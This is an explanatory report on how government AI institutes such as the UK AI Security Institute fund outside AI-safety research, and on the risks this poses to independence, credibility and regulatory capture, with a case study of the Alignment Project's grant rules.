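# Independence and credibility when government AI institutes fund outside research on AI risk

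## What government AI institutes are and how they pay for outside research

A government AI institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI for risks, such as its potential to help someone plan a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon. Britain founded the first in November 2023, the month of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The institutes do much of their research themselves, but some also pay universities, charities and companies to do part of it. Such work is commissioned research, meaning research done outside government that a government body pays for and whose subject it at least partly sets.

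Whoever pays for research can influence it, which raises three questions: whether the money changes which problems researchers study, whether the results are independent of the funder and believed to be so, and whether the results reach policy. The oldest AI institute turned three in November 2026, so its record provides little evidence on these questions. Most of the evidence comes from environmental and health regulators, which have paid for outside research for decades.

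### Where the institutes sit in government

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, answers to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. It was previously part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which its website still names as its parent. In July 2026 the government announced that it would divide that department's functions among other departments, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet assigns the institute to the Cabinet Office. The institute therefore works closer to the Prime Minister than it did a year ago. The same reshuffle created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, with economic growth among its aims. The AI minister now has a seat at the cabinet table, according to the minister's own speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age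 of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

Its American counterpart is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or US CAISI. The "US" distinguishes it from Canada's institute, which has the same initials. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government now says "super intelligence" where it used to say "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. The institute has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. US CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director, according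 to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

The American institute's mandate is unusually explicit about whom it serves. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, and lists among its duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. If such a body funds a study of, for example, whether stricter rules abroad have made AI safer, it has a declared interest in the answer.

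Canada launched its institute in November 2024 inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department. It splits its research between the National Research Council, a federal agency that carries out projects for government, and CIFAR, a research charity that funds academics to pursue their own proposals. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and unlike the others it is backed by legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models and fine them.

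### Why an institute buys research it could do itself

The most obvious reason for government AI institutes to fund outside research is to gain expertise they lack. The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, who track AI development, evaluate risks to national security and public safety, and work on remedies. But its grant programmes cover how AI might fail in financial markets, health care and energy grids, and a team of that size cannot have specialists in all of these fields. Hiring more is hard because the institute pays less than the private sector.

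FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes an American example. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with US CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models. The best answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognised a possible dual use. According to the company, the government chose chemistry and contributed knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed expertise in building the test. Scale also sells testing to private clients, so the government got this expertise from a firm with commercial interests in the field.

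Outside research can also start quickly. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, planned to shortlist applicants within two to four weeks, allow about two more weeks for the full proposal and decide within another four. If the timetable holds, applicants wait at most about ten weeks from first application to decision.

Outside researchers also have more distance from ministers. Institute staff are civil servants, and a minister can change their remit. When the minister then responsible renamed UK AISI in 2025, the announcement to UK Parliament stated that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". A university group can study bias whatever a minister thinks of the subject, and can publish an awkward finding without appearing to speak for the government. That distance may shrink when the institute funds the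 group.

Buying research also takes staff time, because somebody has to write the calls, read the bids and follow the projects. For this reason, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI should not become a research funder and should keep its technical staff for work that only it can do. UK AISI already funds research on a modest scale. Its Challenge Fund is worth £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and an earlier scheme, for risks to society's wider systems, is paying for 20 projects.

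### Five ways to commission research

The arrangements below run from the most control for the funder to the least. The entries describe usual practice, and individual agreements vary.

| Form | Who picks the question | Who picks the researcher | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or tender | The funder, in a written specification | The funder, by scoring bids | Often the funder; otherwise the funder gets broad rights of use |
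| Cooperative agreement | Funder and researcher together, on the funder's theme | The funder, usually after a competition | Usually the researcher, with a licence for the funder |
| Directed grant | The researcher, within the funder's priorities | The funder | Usually the researcher, often with a licence for the funder |
| Pooled fund with co-funders | The researcher, within priorities that the partners may negotiate | The lead funder or a panel, sometimes with a say for co-funders | Usually the researcher, on terms particular to the fund |
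| Grant from a separate research council | The researcher, sometimes within a broad theme | The council, on the advice of other scientists | Usually the researcher's university |

In the United States, the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 sets out when an agency should use a contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. It uses a contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for its own use. When it mainly wants to support work that serves a public purpose, it uses a grant, or a cooperative agreement if it expects to be substantially involved in the work. The EU AI Office buys technical help with AI safety by tender, and the Commission's standard service contracts give the EU ownership of the results. In 2024 the American agency NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a cooperative research centre on testing AI, an award close to a cooperative agreement.

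DualChem is not in the table because the government steered its subject but did not pay for the research. Scale and US CAISI worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to its partner, but not money.

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund shows how much a funder can direct research through a grant. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad. According to the institute's *Grants* page, proposals must fit its remit, and those on its priority areas are particularly welcome, though it will consider other topics. Shortlisted applicants revise their proposals with a "Research Sponsor" from the institute before it decides whether to fund them. Winners attend regular progress meetings, and the institute normally pays them monthly in arrears,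 once they have reported on their milestones. The researcher therefore formally proposes the question, but a member of the institute's staff helps to word it, and the institute can withhold payment if the work departs from the plan. Some of this is ordinary care with public money, and a sponsor who knows the field may well improve a proposal. The page leaves open who owns the results.

In a pooled fund, the state body shares costs with co-funders, which are companies, charities or other governments that contribute money or computing. The main example in this field is UK AISI's Alignment Project, whose partners include AI companies. Adding funders can reduce the power of each, but it also brings in interests that the state body does not have. One remedy is a firewall, a rule or separate body that keeps funders from selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. The Health Effects Institute, which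 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund jointly, has used one since 1980.

Research councils are the most independent of the funder. In Britain, ministers set the councils' budgets and broad priorities, while scientists judge individual proposals, a convention known as the Haldane principle. However, the order in the table is only a rough guide to how much control a funder has. A council can run a narrow call for proposals because a ministry asked for it, and some contract managers may interfere less than some grant sponsors.

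### Independence, credibility and uptake

"Independent" can mean three things. Formal independence is the legal and contractual protection researchers have from their funder, such as a guaranteed right to publish. Actual independence is how little the funder's interests influence which question researchers choose and how they conduct and report the research. Perceived independence is how independent an audience believes the research to be.

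A university team might have a Challenge Fund grant and a firm right to publish, but its sponsor at the institute could still persuade it to drop a question about how officials use AI and study cyberattacks instead. The team would have full formal independence but less actual independence, because the funder changed its question. Perceived independence would depend on the reader. One might trust the study because it carries a university's name. Another might wrongly suspect political steering because the institute's chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records.

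Credibility is the degree to which an audience both has reason to believe a finding and does believe it. An audience may believe a poor study because it carries a reassuring logo, or reject a sound one because its funder is unpopular.

Capture occurs when a public body's work is steered towards the interests of those it oversees and away from the public interest. The term fits awkwardly where a government has openly told a body to help industry, as with US CAISI, because that is a political choice voters can see and reverse. In either case, though, researchers seeking grants may find the same questions excluded from funding.

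Regulatory science is research done or assembled to inform a regulator's decision, such as a limit on a pollutant. Uptake is the use of research in policy. Research may change a decision, change how officials understand a problem, or justify a choice they have already made. NIST, for instance, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra help that an AI model gives its user. If the final text drew on DualChem, which measures uplift in chemistry, anyone could see the uptake. If DualChem only led an official to worry less about openly harmful requests and more about ambiguous ones, that would also be uptake, but there might be no record of it.

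### What environmental and health research can teach, and where the comparison fails

Regulators of air, chemicals and medicines have relied for decades on studies that interested parties paid for. The records of this include contracts, inquiries, court files and enough published studies for researchers to look for a funding effect, a statistical association between who paid for a study and what it concluded. AI institutes have funded too few projects, over too short a time, for researchers to do this yet.

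The comparison has two weak points. The first is that AI companies control access to the systems under study. A scientist can measure soot in a street without any polluter's permission, but a grant-holder can examine an unreleased AI model only if its developer agrees. In September 2026 even UK AISI lost that agreement. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers, saying that it first wanted to be sure US systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House reversed course after 17 days, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted as a softer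 line on international safety work. Still, an institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access has a reason to avoid offending them, and so may the researchers it funds. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying models that anyone can download. UK AISI found that recent ones perform about as well on cyber tasks as the closed models of four to seven months earlier, so research on them runs somewhat behind.

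Most AI institutes also cannot regulate. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* that UK AISI "is not a regulator" and counted the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. This may change, because in October the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). A study of an air pollutant can feed into a legal limit, so industry has a strong motive to contest it and historians can trace it to a decision. For now, a study for UK AISI or US CAISI usually has no such decision to inform. Lessons from environmental and health regulation about how research gets used therefore apply most directly to the EU AI Office, where a commissioned test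 could become evidence for a fine.

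## How a funder can influence research: theory and a worked example

Economists would call the relationship between an AI institute and its grant-holders a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work that the principal cannot fully observe. An institute that pays a university to test an AI system sees the proposal, the progress reports and the final paper, but not how hard the team looked for failures. The team also knew better than the institute what was feasible.

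The usual worry in this theory is that the agent will do too little. The standard remedies are to check the work in stages, pay for results and make future business depend on past performance. UK AISI's Challenge Fund uses some of these through its sponsors, progress meetings and payment after milestones. In research, these remedies give someone who wants the next grant a reason to work hard, but also a reason to reach findings the funder will like, and every progress meeting is a chance to learn which findings those are.

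The theory also takes the principal's aims as given, which is a problem here because the funder is itself an agent. Taxpayers rely on ministers, who rely on the institute, which relies on researchers. If a minister would rather not hear about a risk, a researcher who goes along with the minister fails the public.

### Five channels of influence

Suppose an institute pays for a study of whether attackers could trick the AI agents that help run an electricity grid into cutting off supply. The institute could influence the answer through any of five channels.

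| Channel | What the institute might do | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Ask about attackers but not about errors in normal operation | The call for proposals, but not the topics dropped from earlier drafts |
| Choice of researcher | Pick a team that has worked for the supplier of the agents | The winner's name, but rarely the losing bids |
| Conduct | Suggest a short test that uses a few well-known attacks | The methods, if the paper describes them in enough detail |
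| Publication | Ask for a delay, softer wording or no paper at all | Usually nothing, unless there is a public record that the study began |
| Renewal | Refuse the team another grant after an unwelcome result | The end of the funding, but not the reason |

Most of these powers have proper uses. Somebody has to choose the research question, and an institute may have good reason to withhold the exact details of an attack that would black out a city. The surveys of researchers discussed later cover how often funders abuse these powers.

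Unlike the other channels, renewal can influence research without the funder doing anything. A team may avoid a subject because it expects an awkward result to lose it the next grant, and it may be wrong about what the funder wants. A contractual right to publish does not help, because the team never produces a result to publish.

### Rothschild's case for letting the funder choose

Some people think a government funder should control the research question. The best-known British argument for this came from Lord Rothschild, a former research coordinator at Shell who ran the government's internal think tank. In a 1971 report he proposed a customer-contractor principle for all applied research, meaning research with a practical aim: "The customer says what he wants; the contractor does it (if he can)". The customer would be a government department, advised by its own chief scientist, and it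 would also pay for the work. Rothschild argued that the people responsible for meeting the nation's needs were better qualified than scientists, however distinguished, to decide what those needs were.

*The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D* (Parker, 2016) recounts that Rothschild wanted to move 77% of the Agricultural Research Council's government funding to departments, along with 50% of the Natural Environment Research Council's and 25% of the Medical Research Council's.

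Scientists objected strongly. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, thought it wholly unreasonable for politicians, rather than the scientists doing the work, to direct applied research, according to its notice for a lecture on the dispute (Royal Society, 2013). Other critics accused Rothschild of flouting the Haldane principle, or pointed out that he gave no reasoning for his percentages. Bernard Dixon, writing in The Spectator (1971), wanted the government to try the scheme in some areas and keep it well away from others.

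The government adopted the principle in 1972, cut the proposed transfers by about 30% and had moved the money by 1974. In 1977 a speaker in the House of Lords thought most people had come to accept contracts as a good idea (Hansard, 1977). Medicine was an exception, and the government returned the transferred funds to the Medical Research Council in 1981 (Davies, 2018, *Rothschild reversed*).

Parker, a former deputy chief scientific adviser at the environment department, makes the more practical objection that placing contracts came to dominate government scientists' work. When the agriculture ministry broke its large research programmes into small projects in the late 1980s, its science staff roughly tripled, but a smaller share of their effort went into monitoring the work or analysing what it meant for policy. Parker also doubts that the ministry chose its research questions well. When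 it stopped paying for research that it thought industry should fund, industry took up only a limited amount. This is one insider's recollection, mainly of two departments, but it supports Cavanaugh and Camilleri's view that UK AISI should keep its technical staff for other work.

Under Rothschild's principle, government departments choose the research questions. The principle doesn't cover who decides whether an unwelcome answer gets published, so a government could accept it and still bar departments from interfering with the answers.

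### What closeness to policymakers gains and costs

Rothschild's scheme was meant to make research more useful to government. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) argue in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* that research is more likely to influence decisions when it is salient, credible and legitimate. Research is salient when it is relevant to what decision-makers need. It is credible, in their narrower use of the word, when its evidence and arguments are scientifically adequate. It is legitimate when the process is perceived as unbiased and fair to people with different values and interests. Efforts to increase one of these qualities often reduce the others, so making research more useful to government can make it less credible or legitimate.

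In the grid study, an institute official who attends the team's meetings may know that ministers will decide on new rules for grid operators in March. The official can steer the team towards a result that ministers can use by then, which increases salience. But the deadline may leave time for only a few attacks, which weakens the evidence. A consumer group that was not at the meetings may also dismiss the result as the government's own.

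The institute could change this trade-off by agreeing the question with officials and then leaving the team alone, or by inviting critics to help frame the question, which would take longer. Cash and colleagues found that efforts to connect science with policy worked better when someone took serious responsibility for managing the boundary between experts and decision-makers. Their evidence comes from case studies of environment and development programmes, so it supports the general pattern better than any estimate of how large the effect is.

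### When influence becomes capture

Closeness to companies also creates a risk of capture. The modern theory of capture starts with the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. A firm might want a licensing rule, for instance, because it keeps out competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. An essay in ProMarket fifty years later praised the article's contribution but listed Stigler's claim about industry and regulation as the leading example of overclaiming.

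The main dispute is about evidence. Stigler advised researchers to work out a policy's real purpose from its effects, by looking at who gained and who lost. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this, because almost every policy benefits somebody and a search for winners will therefore nearly always succeed. They ask anyone alleging capture to do three things:

- State what the public interest required, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
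- Show that policy moved away from it and towards the interest of the industry.
- Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive for capture does not prove that capture occurred. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer, advised a client not to seek the abolition of the new railroad regulator, because it would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter proves only that one person with a stake in the outcome predicted capture, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that capture happened.

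Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap or completely replace it. They accept that their test may miss some real cases of capture, but think false accusations are currently the more common mistake.

Regulators can also favour an industry without any bribe or promise of a job. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, higher in status, or in their social circle. In one of the supporting experiments, officers in a Swiss army training programme were randomly assigned to platoons and trusted members of their own platoon more than others. Staff at an AI institute who trained alongside company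 researchers could be similarly inclined to trust them. However, Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that a shared outlook decided a policy, and Carpenter and Moss hold such claims to the same three requirements.

Control of information is another route to influence. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who uses "information capture" for cases in which interest groups bury a regulator in complex material that it must consider by law. An AI company can also supply too little information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation and unequal information among the conditions that make capture more likely, and gives AI as a prime example.

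### Applying the test to AI institutes

Someone investigating whether a company influences an institute by controlling access to unreleased models would first need a standard for the public interest. Carpenter, in a separate article for ProMarket, suggests using the purposes that legislators wrote into law. That could work for the EU AI Office. It works less well for UK AISI, because ministers can change its remit. It hardly works for US CAISI, whose mandate already includes serving industry, because a study that suited AI companies might fully meet that mandate.

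The investigator would then have to show that the institute's research changed and trace the change to the company. The White House asked companies to keep new models from British testers, which showed how much leverage control of access can give. This would be evidence that the companies had captured UK AISI only if the institute had then changed its research in their favour and the companies had sought that result.

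When a minister influences researchers through an institute, it can be hard to judge whether this is capture. Carpenter and Moss allow that interests other than industry can capture a regulator, but a minister has a democratic mandate to set priorities. When the minister responsible announced in 2025 that UK AISI's work did not centre on bias, the action and the intent were both public. An investigator could count grants on bias before and after the announcement, but whether any decline harmed the public interest would remain a political argument. Blocking an alarming result is easier to judge, since few accounts of the public interest favour keeping officials ignorant of a danger, though publishing some details might help an attacker.

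A researcher may also abandon a question about bias, or avoid annoying a company whose models the project needs, without being asked to. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture if nobody intended it, but the research would still be less independent.

The largest recent attempt to document capture by AI companies falls well short of the stricter test. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, officials moving to industry jobs and company funding of outside research. They looked for these in 100 news articles, 25 picked at random from a set that researchers had collected on the subject and 75 taken from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. They counted 249 instances and found none in 11 of the articles, all from Reuters.

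The numbers depend heavily on the choice of articles and coders. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had collected but only 3% of those from Reuters. Two people coded each article. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any labels they could not agree on.

The articles report companies trying to influence policy, which is part of what Carpenter and Moss require. But the study counted instances whether or not the attempt changed any rule, and many instances concern companies that ignored or misread existing laws, which can happen without regulatory capture. Birhane and colleagues also did not set out, article by article, what the public interest required, and they say they measured neither the extent of capture nor its effect on regulation. Their list of 249 instances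 is useful for deciding what to look for at an AI institute, but it does not show how many decisions were captured.

### A worked example: blocking half of all alarms

Influence on publication can be worked through with simple arithmetic. Return to the electricity grid, and suppose that the hazard is 50% likely to be real. A study raises the alarm 80% of the time if the hazard is real and 10% of the time if it is not. The sponsor blocks half of all alarming results, whether they are right or wrong, and no reassuring ones. These figures are invented. For every 100 studies, they give the following results:

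| Result | Hazard real: completed | Hazard real: published | No hazard: completed | No hazard: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 80 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Reassuring | 20 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 100 | 95 |
| Share reassuring | 20% | 33% | 90% | 95% |

If the hazard is real, reassuring papers rise from 20% to 33% of those published, even though every published paper is honest. Someone reviewing the literature would see more disagreement than the research produced. The effect is greater when there is only one study, since the chance that the public gets a warning of a real hazard falls from 80% to 40%.

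Now suppose a reader knows that an institute commissioned a study, that it never appeared, and that the sponsor blocks only alarms. The reader can infer that the study raised an alarm. The probability that a study correctly raises an alarm and the sponsor blocks it is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20. For a false alarm it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025. The chance that the hazard is real is therefore 0.20 ÷ 0.225, or 89%. The reader would have concluded the same from the published paper, so blocking it does not change the reader's estimate.

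Most readers do not know what an institute has commissioned. A reader who thinks there was a 10% chance that anyone had commissioned such a study should move only from 50% to 51% when no paper appears. This is the argument for public registers of studies, discussed in a later section.

Even with a register, 89% is too high if studies also go missing for ordinary reasons. Suppose 10% of all studies, whatever their results, never appear because a lead researcher changes jobs or a team runs out of time. A missing study then implies a 76% chance of a real hazard.

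Influence on how a study is conducted can mislead even a reader who has a complete register. Suppose the sponsor blocks nothing but persuades the team to use a weaker test, which detects a real hazard only 40% of the time and still raises false alarms 10% of the time. When a hazard is real, the public again gets a warning 40% of the time, but the other 60% of studies now appear as reassuring papers. A reader who believes the test detects 80% of real hazards will conclude from a reassuring paper that the chance of a hazard is 18%, when it is 40%. No study is missing from the register, so the reader would have to spot the weakness in the paper's methods.

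## What the rules of the UK Alignment Project show

UK AISI has published enough about its largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, for outsiders to check its rules against the five channels of influence. The scheme pays for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. UK AISI wrote the rules before any applications arrived, so they show who had the power to influence research but not how anyone used it. Later announcements, and posts by the people who ran the fund, provide some information about how that power was used.

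### Who pays

The fund opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists nine partners besides UK AISI, including Canada's AI institute, the public funder UK Research and Innovation, the charity Schmidt Sciences and two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Amazon offered up to £5 million of cloud computing. By February 2026 six more partners had joined, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI institute. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the fund's total by then as £27 million.

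OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. The announcements give an amount for only one other partner's contribution, Amazon's computing, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the money comes from companies that build AI. Some partners are venture investors, who can buy a stake in an applicant company instead of giving it a grant.

This is a lot of money for a small field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment work in 2024. The Alignment Project started with roughly $20 million, though that money may be spread over projects lasting up to two years. A researcher who disagrees with UK AISI about which problems matter can apply to other funders, but these are not entirely separate from UK AISI. For example, the head of the Engineering and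 Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UK Research and Innovation, welcomed the fund as a way for the council to coordinate its efforts with UK AISI.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants began with a short form, which allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on the deliverables and timetable, and 200 on the budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required every proposal to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and to come from a team likely to deliver it. An actionable proposal needed clear outputs and a plan for getting the findings to people who could use them, and applicants had to consider how the work fitted "industry or regulatory needs".

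A government has good reason to want research that somebody will use. But the test of whether research will be used could count against a project that is likely to show that a popular safety method fails, since that result gives a company nothing to adopt. A regulator might value the same result highly, so the project's chances depend largely on whether the reviewer has companies or regulators in mind. Grantees are also not allowed to spend the money on lobbying. This restriction is common on public grants, but it leaves grantees to judge when sharing a finding with officials becomes lobbying.

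Research Sponsors from UK AISI reviewed the short forms. Each shortlisted applicant then had three or four weeks to develop a full proposal with a sponsor, who could comment on its aims, methods and budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors stay off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", the risk that they might favour projects they had helped to write. The panel makes recommendations and a selection board decides.

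More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, spread over eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At least 700 applications were therefore rejected at the first stage, where the sponsors reviewed them, and 41 at the second, where the panel did. The rule that keeps sponsors off the panel covered only about one rejection in eighteen. Many of the 700 were probably weak or ineligible, but if the sponsors had a narrow view of the field, the panel could not reconsider applications they had already rejected.

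Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, wrote on Bluesky that he and the alignment team had reviewed the applications and found about 100 of them very promising. The timetable left a week between the closing date and the shortlist. If every applicant had used the full word limits, 800 forms would have totalled nearly a million words. Applications opened six weeks before the deadline, so the team could start early, and specialists can often spot a poor idea quickly. But fast reading by one team favours ideas that the team already understands. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback, so they could not tell whether the problem was their topic or the quality of their proposal.

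### Where the rules leave room for influence

The guidance and the answers to applicants' questions give funders some power through every one of the five channels.

| Channel | What the rules let funders do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Favour priority topics and suggest changes to shortlisted proposals | Other topics relevant to AI safety remain eligible |
| Choice of researcher | Score full applications by each funder's own criteria | Sponsors do not sit on the final panel |
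| Conduct | Hold regular calls, typically monthly, and pay against milestones | Visits to the researchers are not compulsory |
| Publication | Restrict publication, case by case | Researchers own their results |
| Renewal | Give extra money on request, or stop funding and reclaim part of it if a project cannot be completed | A formal review comes before any refund |

UK AISI acknowledges one bias in its choice of questions. Its research agenda describes some topics in much more detail than others, and *Our priority research areas* attributes much of the difference to what UK AISI's staff and their collaborators had already worked on. When it announced the fund on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, UK AISI gave the example of scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Irving helped develop one such method, debate,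 in which two AI systems argue and a person judges.

The institute asks applicants not to treat the level of detail the agenda gives a topic as a sign of its importance. Applicants may still favor the more detailed topics, because it is easier to write a proposal when the agenda lists open problems. The agenda's two overarching questions are how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Both are about making AI safer as developers build it. The fund accepts policy studies that fit these priorities, but a study of whether companies should stop building such systems would be hard to fit in.

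Changes that a sponsor suggests are harder to see. Suppose an applicant proposes to test whether a monitoring method fails, and after three weeks of discussion with the sponsor proposes to improve the method instead. The public would see only the second version. The sponsor may have been right that the first was not feasible, but no one could judge that without comparing the two drafts.

The Alignment Project's payment terms give it more leverage over some grantees than others while the funded work is under way. Like the Challenge Fund, it normally pays monthly in arrears against milestones, and it pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A large university can cover salaries while it disputes whether it has met a milestone, but a charity with four staff may have to give way.

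The rules protect researchers least on publication. UK AISI told applicants that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and the source of the money, and that they should clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results. This guidance sets no maximum delay and does not limit restrictions to dangerous details. Each grantee's funding agreement may be more specific. If it isn't, a university has little room to negotiate a firm right to publish, because the terms are usually fixed.

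The researchers keep the intellectual property in their results, and the fund gets a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. These terms determine who may use a piece of software, but a team can own a finding and still need a funder's agreement to publish it. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, gives its funders no part in decisions about publication.

UK AISI published a full list of the 60 awards. The list works as a partial register, since anyone can check in two years which projects have produced nothing. But it would not show whether a project had changed its research question.

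### OpenAI's statement about its money

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only increased the number of "already-vetted" projects that the fund could support. This seems at odds with the rule in the guidance that each funder may score applications by its own criteria. However, the guidance dates from July 2025, before OpenAI joined, and OpenAI may never have used that option.

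The timing mostly supports OpenAI's account. UK AISI planned to make its decisions in November 2025. Before OpenAI joined, Irving was appealing for another £13 million to £17 million to fund the promising proposals. So by the time OpenAI announced its grant in February, the shortlist existed and experts had reviewed the proposals.

How the fund chose the extra projects remains unclear. The average award was about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution would cover roughly 12 projects. If UK AISI had already ranked the proposals, the new money only moved the cut-off down the list. If the new partners picked from the shortlist themselves, they could have influenced which projects received the money. UK AISI could settle this by releasing a dated ranking, without naming the unsuccessful applicants.

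OpenAI's assurance covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon joined under the original guidance, and their statements in the launch announcement do not mention selection. The assurance also applies only to the current round. UK AISI already depends on OpenAI for access to unreleased models and may hope for a second contribution.

Another question is which research suits the companies. OpenAI argues that AI developers are uniquely placed to do work that needs their most advanced models, while independent researchers can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans. The three projects that UK AISI chose to highlight fit this division of labour. In one, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. In another, two Stanford researchers are developing a way to make the training of AI models more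 predictable. The third is a design for a safer kind of AI system. As UK AISI describes them, none of the projects sets out to test a partner's product, so the partners have little reason to prefer one result over another. That makes biased findings less likely, but it also makes the projects a weak test of the fund's independence. A study of whether OpenAI's safeguards work would test it much better.

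### Advisers with ties to grantees and companies

The highlighted safer design comes from LawZero, a non-profit that is building Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, founded LawZero and is also one of the fund's seven expert advisers.

Whether this overlap matters depends on what the advisers did, and official descriptions of their role vary. The government described the project as "guided by" its advisory board at the launch and as "led by" it in February 2026. On the fund's website, UK AISI says the advisers will guide the fund's "direction and research focus". None of this shows that Bengio or any other adviser chose grants. UK AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, but does not name them in its announcement.

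Two of the other advisers have ties to AI companies. Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which is not a partner in the fund but competes with several companies that are. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in August 2024, a year before the fund opened and about 18 months before OpenAI contributed to it. The fund's website mentions Kolter's post at Carnegie Mellon University but not his OpenAI board seat. A third adviser, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, an independent research organisation. UK AISI points applicants to Redwood's list of research ideas, along with lists from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

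Irving also has a connection to LawZero. His profile on its website, *Geoffrey Irving*, lists his post at UK AISI but no role at LawZero, so the nature of the connection is unclear.

Overlaps like these are hard to avoid in a small field. Excluding everyone with a link to a company or a likely applicant would remove many of the people best able to judge a proposal. The usual solution is to let them advise but have them declare their interests and leave the room when a related application comes up. UK AISI devotes one sentence of its answers to applicants to the subject, saying it will consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. The sentence doesn't specify what counts as a conflict, who decides, or whether the person concerned has to withdraw. UK AISI may have handled the LawZero application properly, and a short public note on who took part in the decision would let others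 confirm it.

### How the earlier schemes differed

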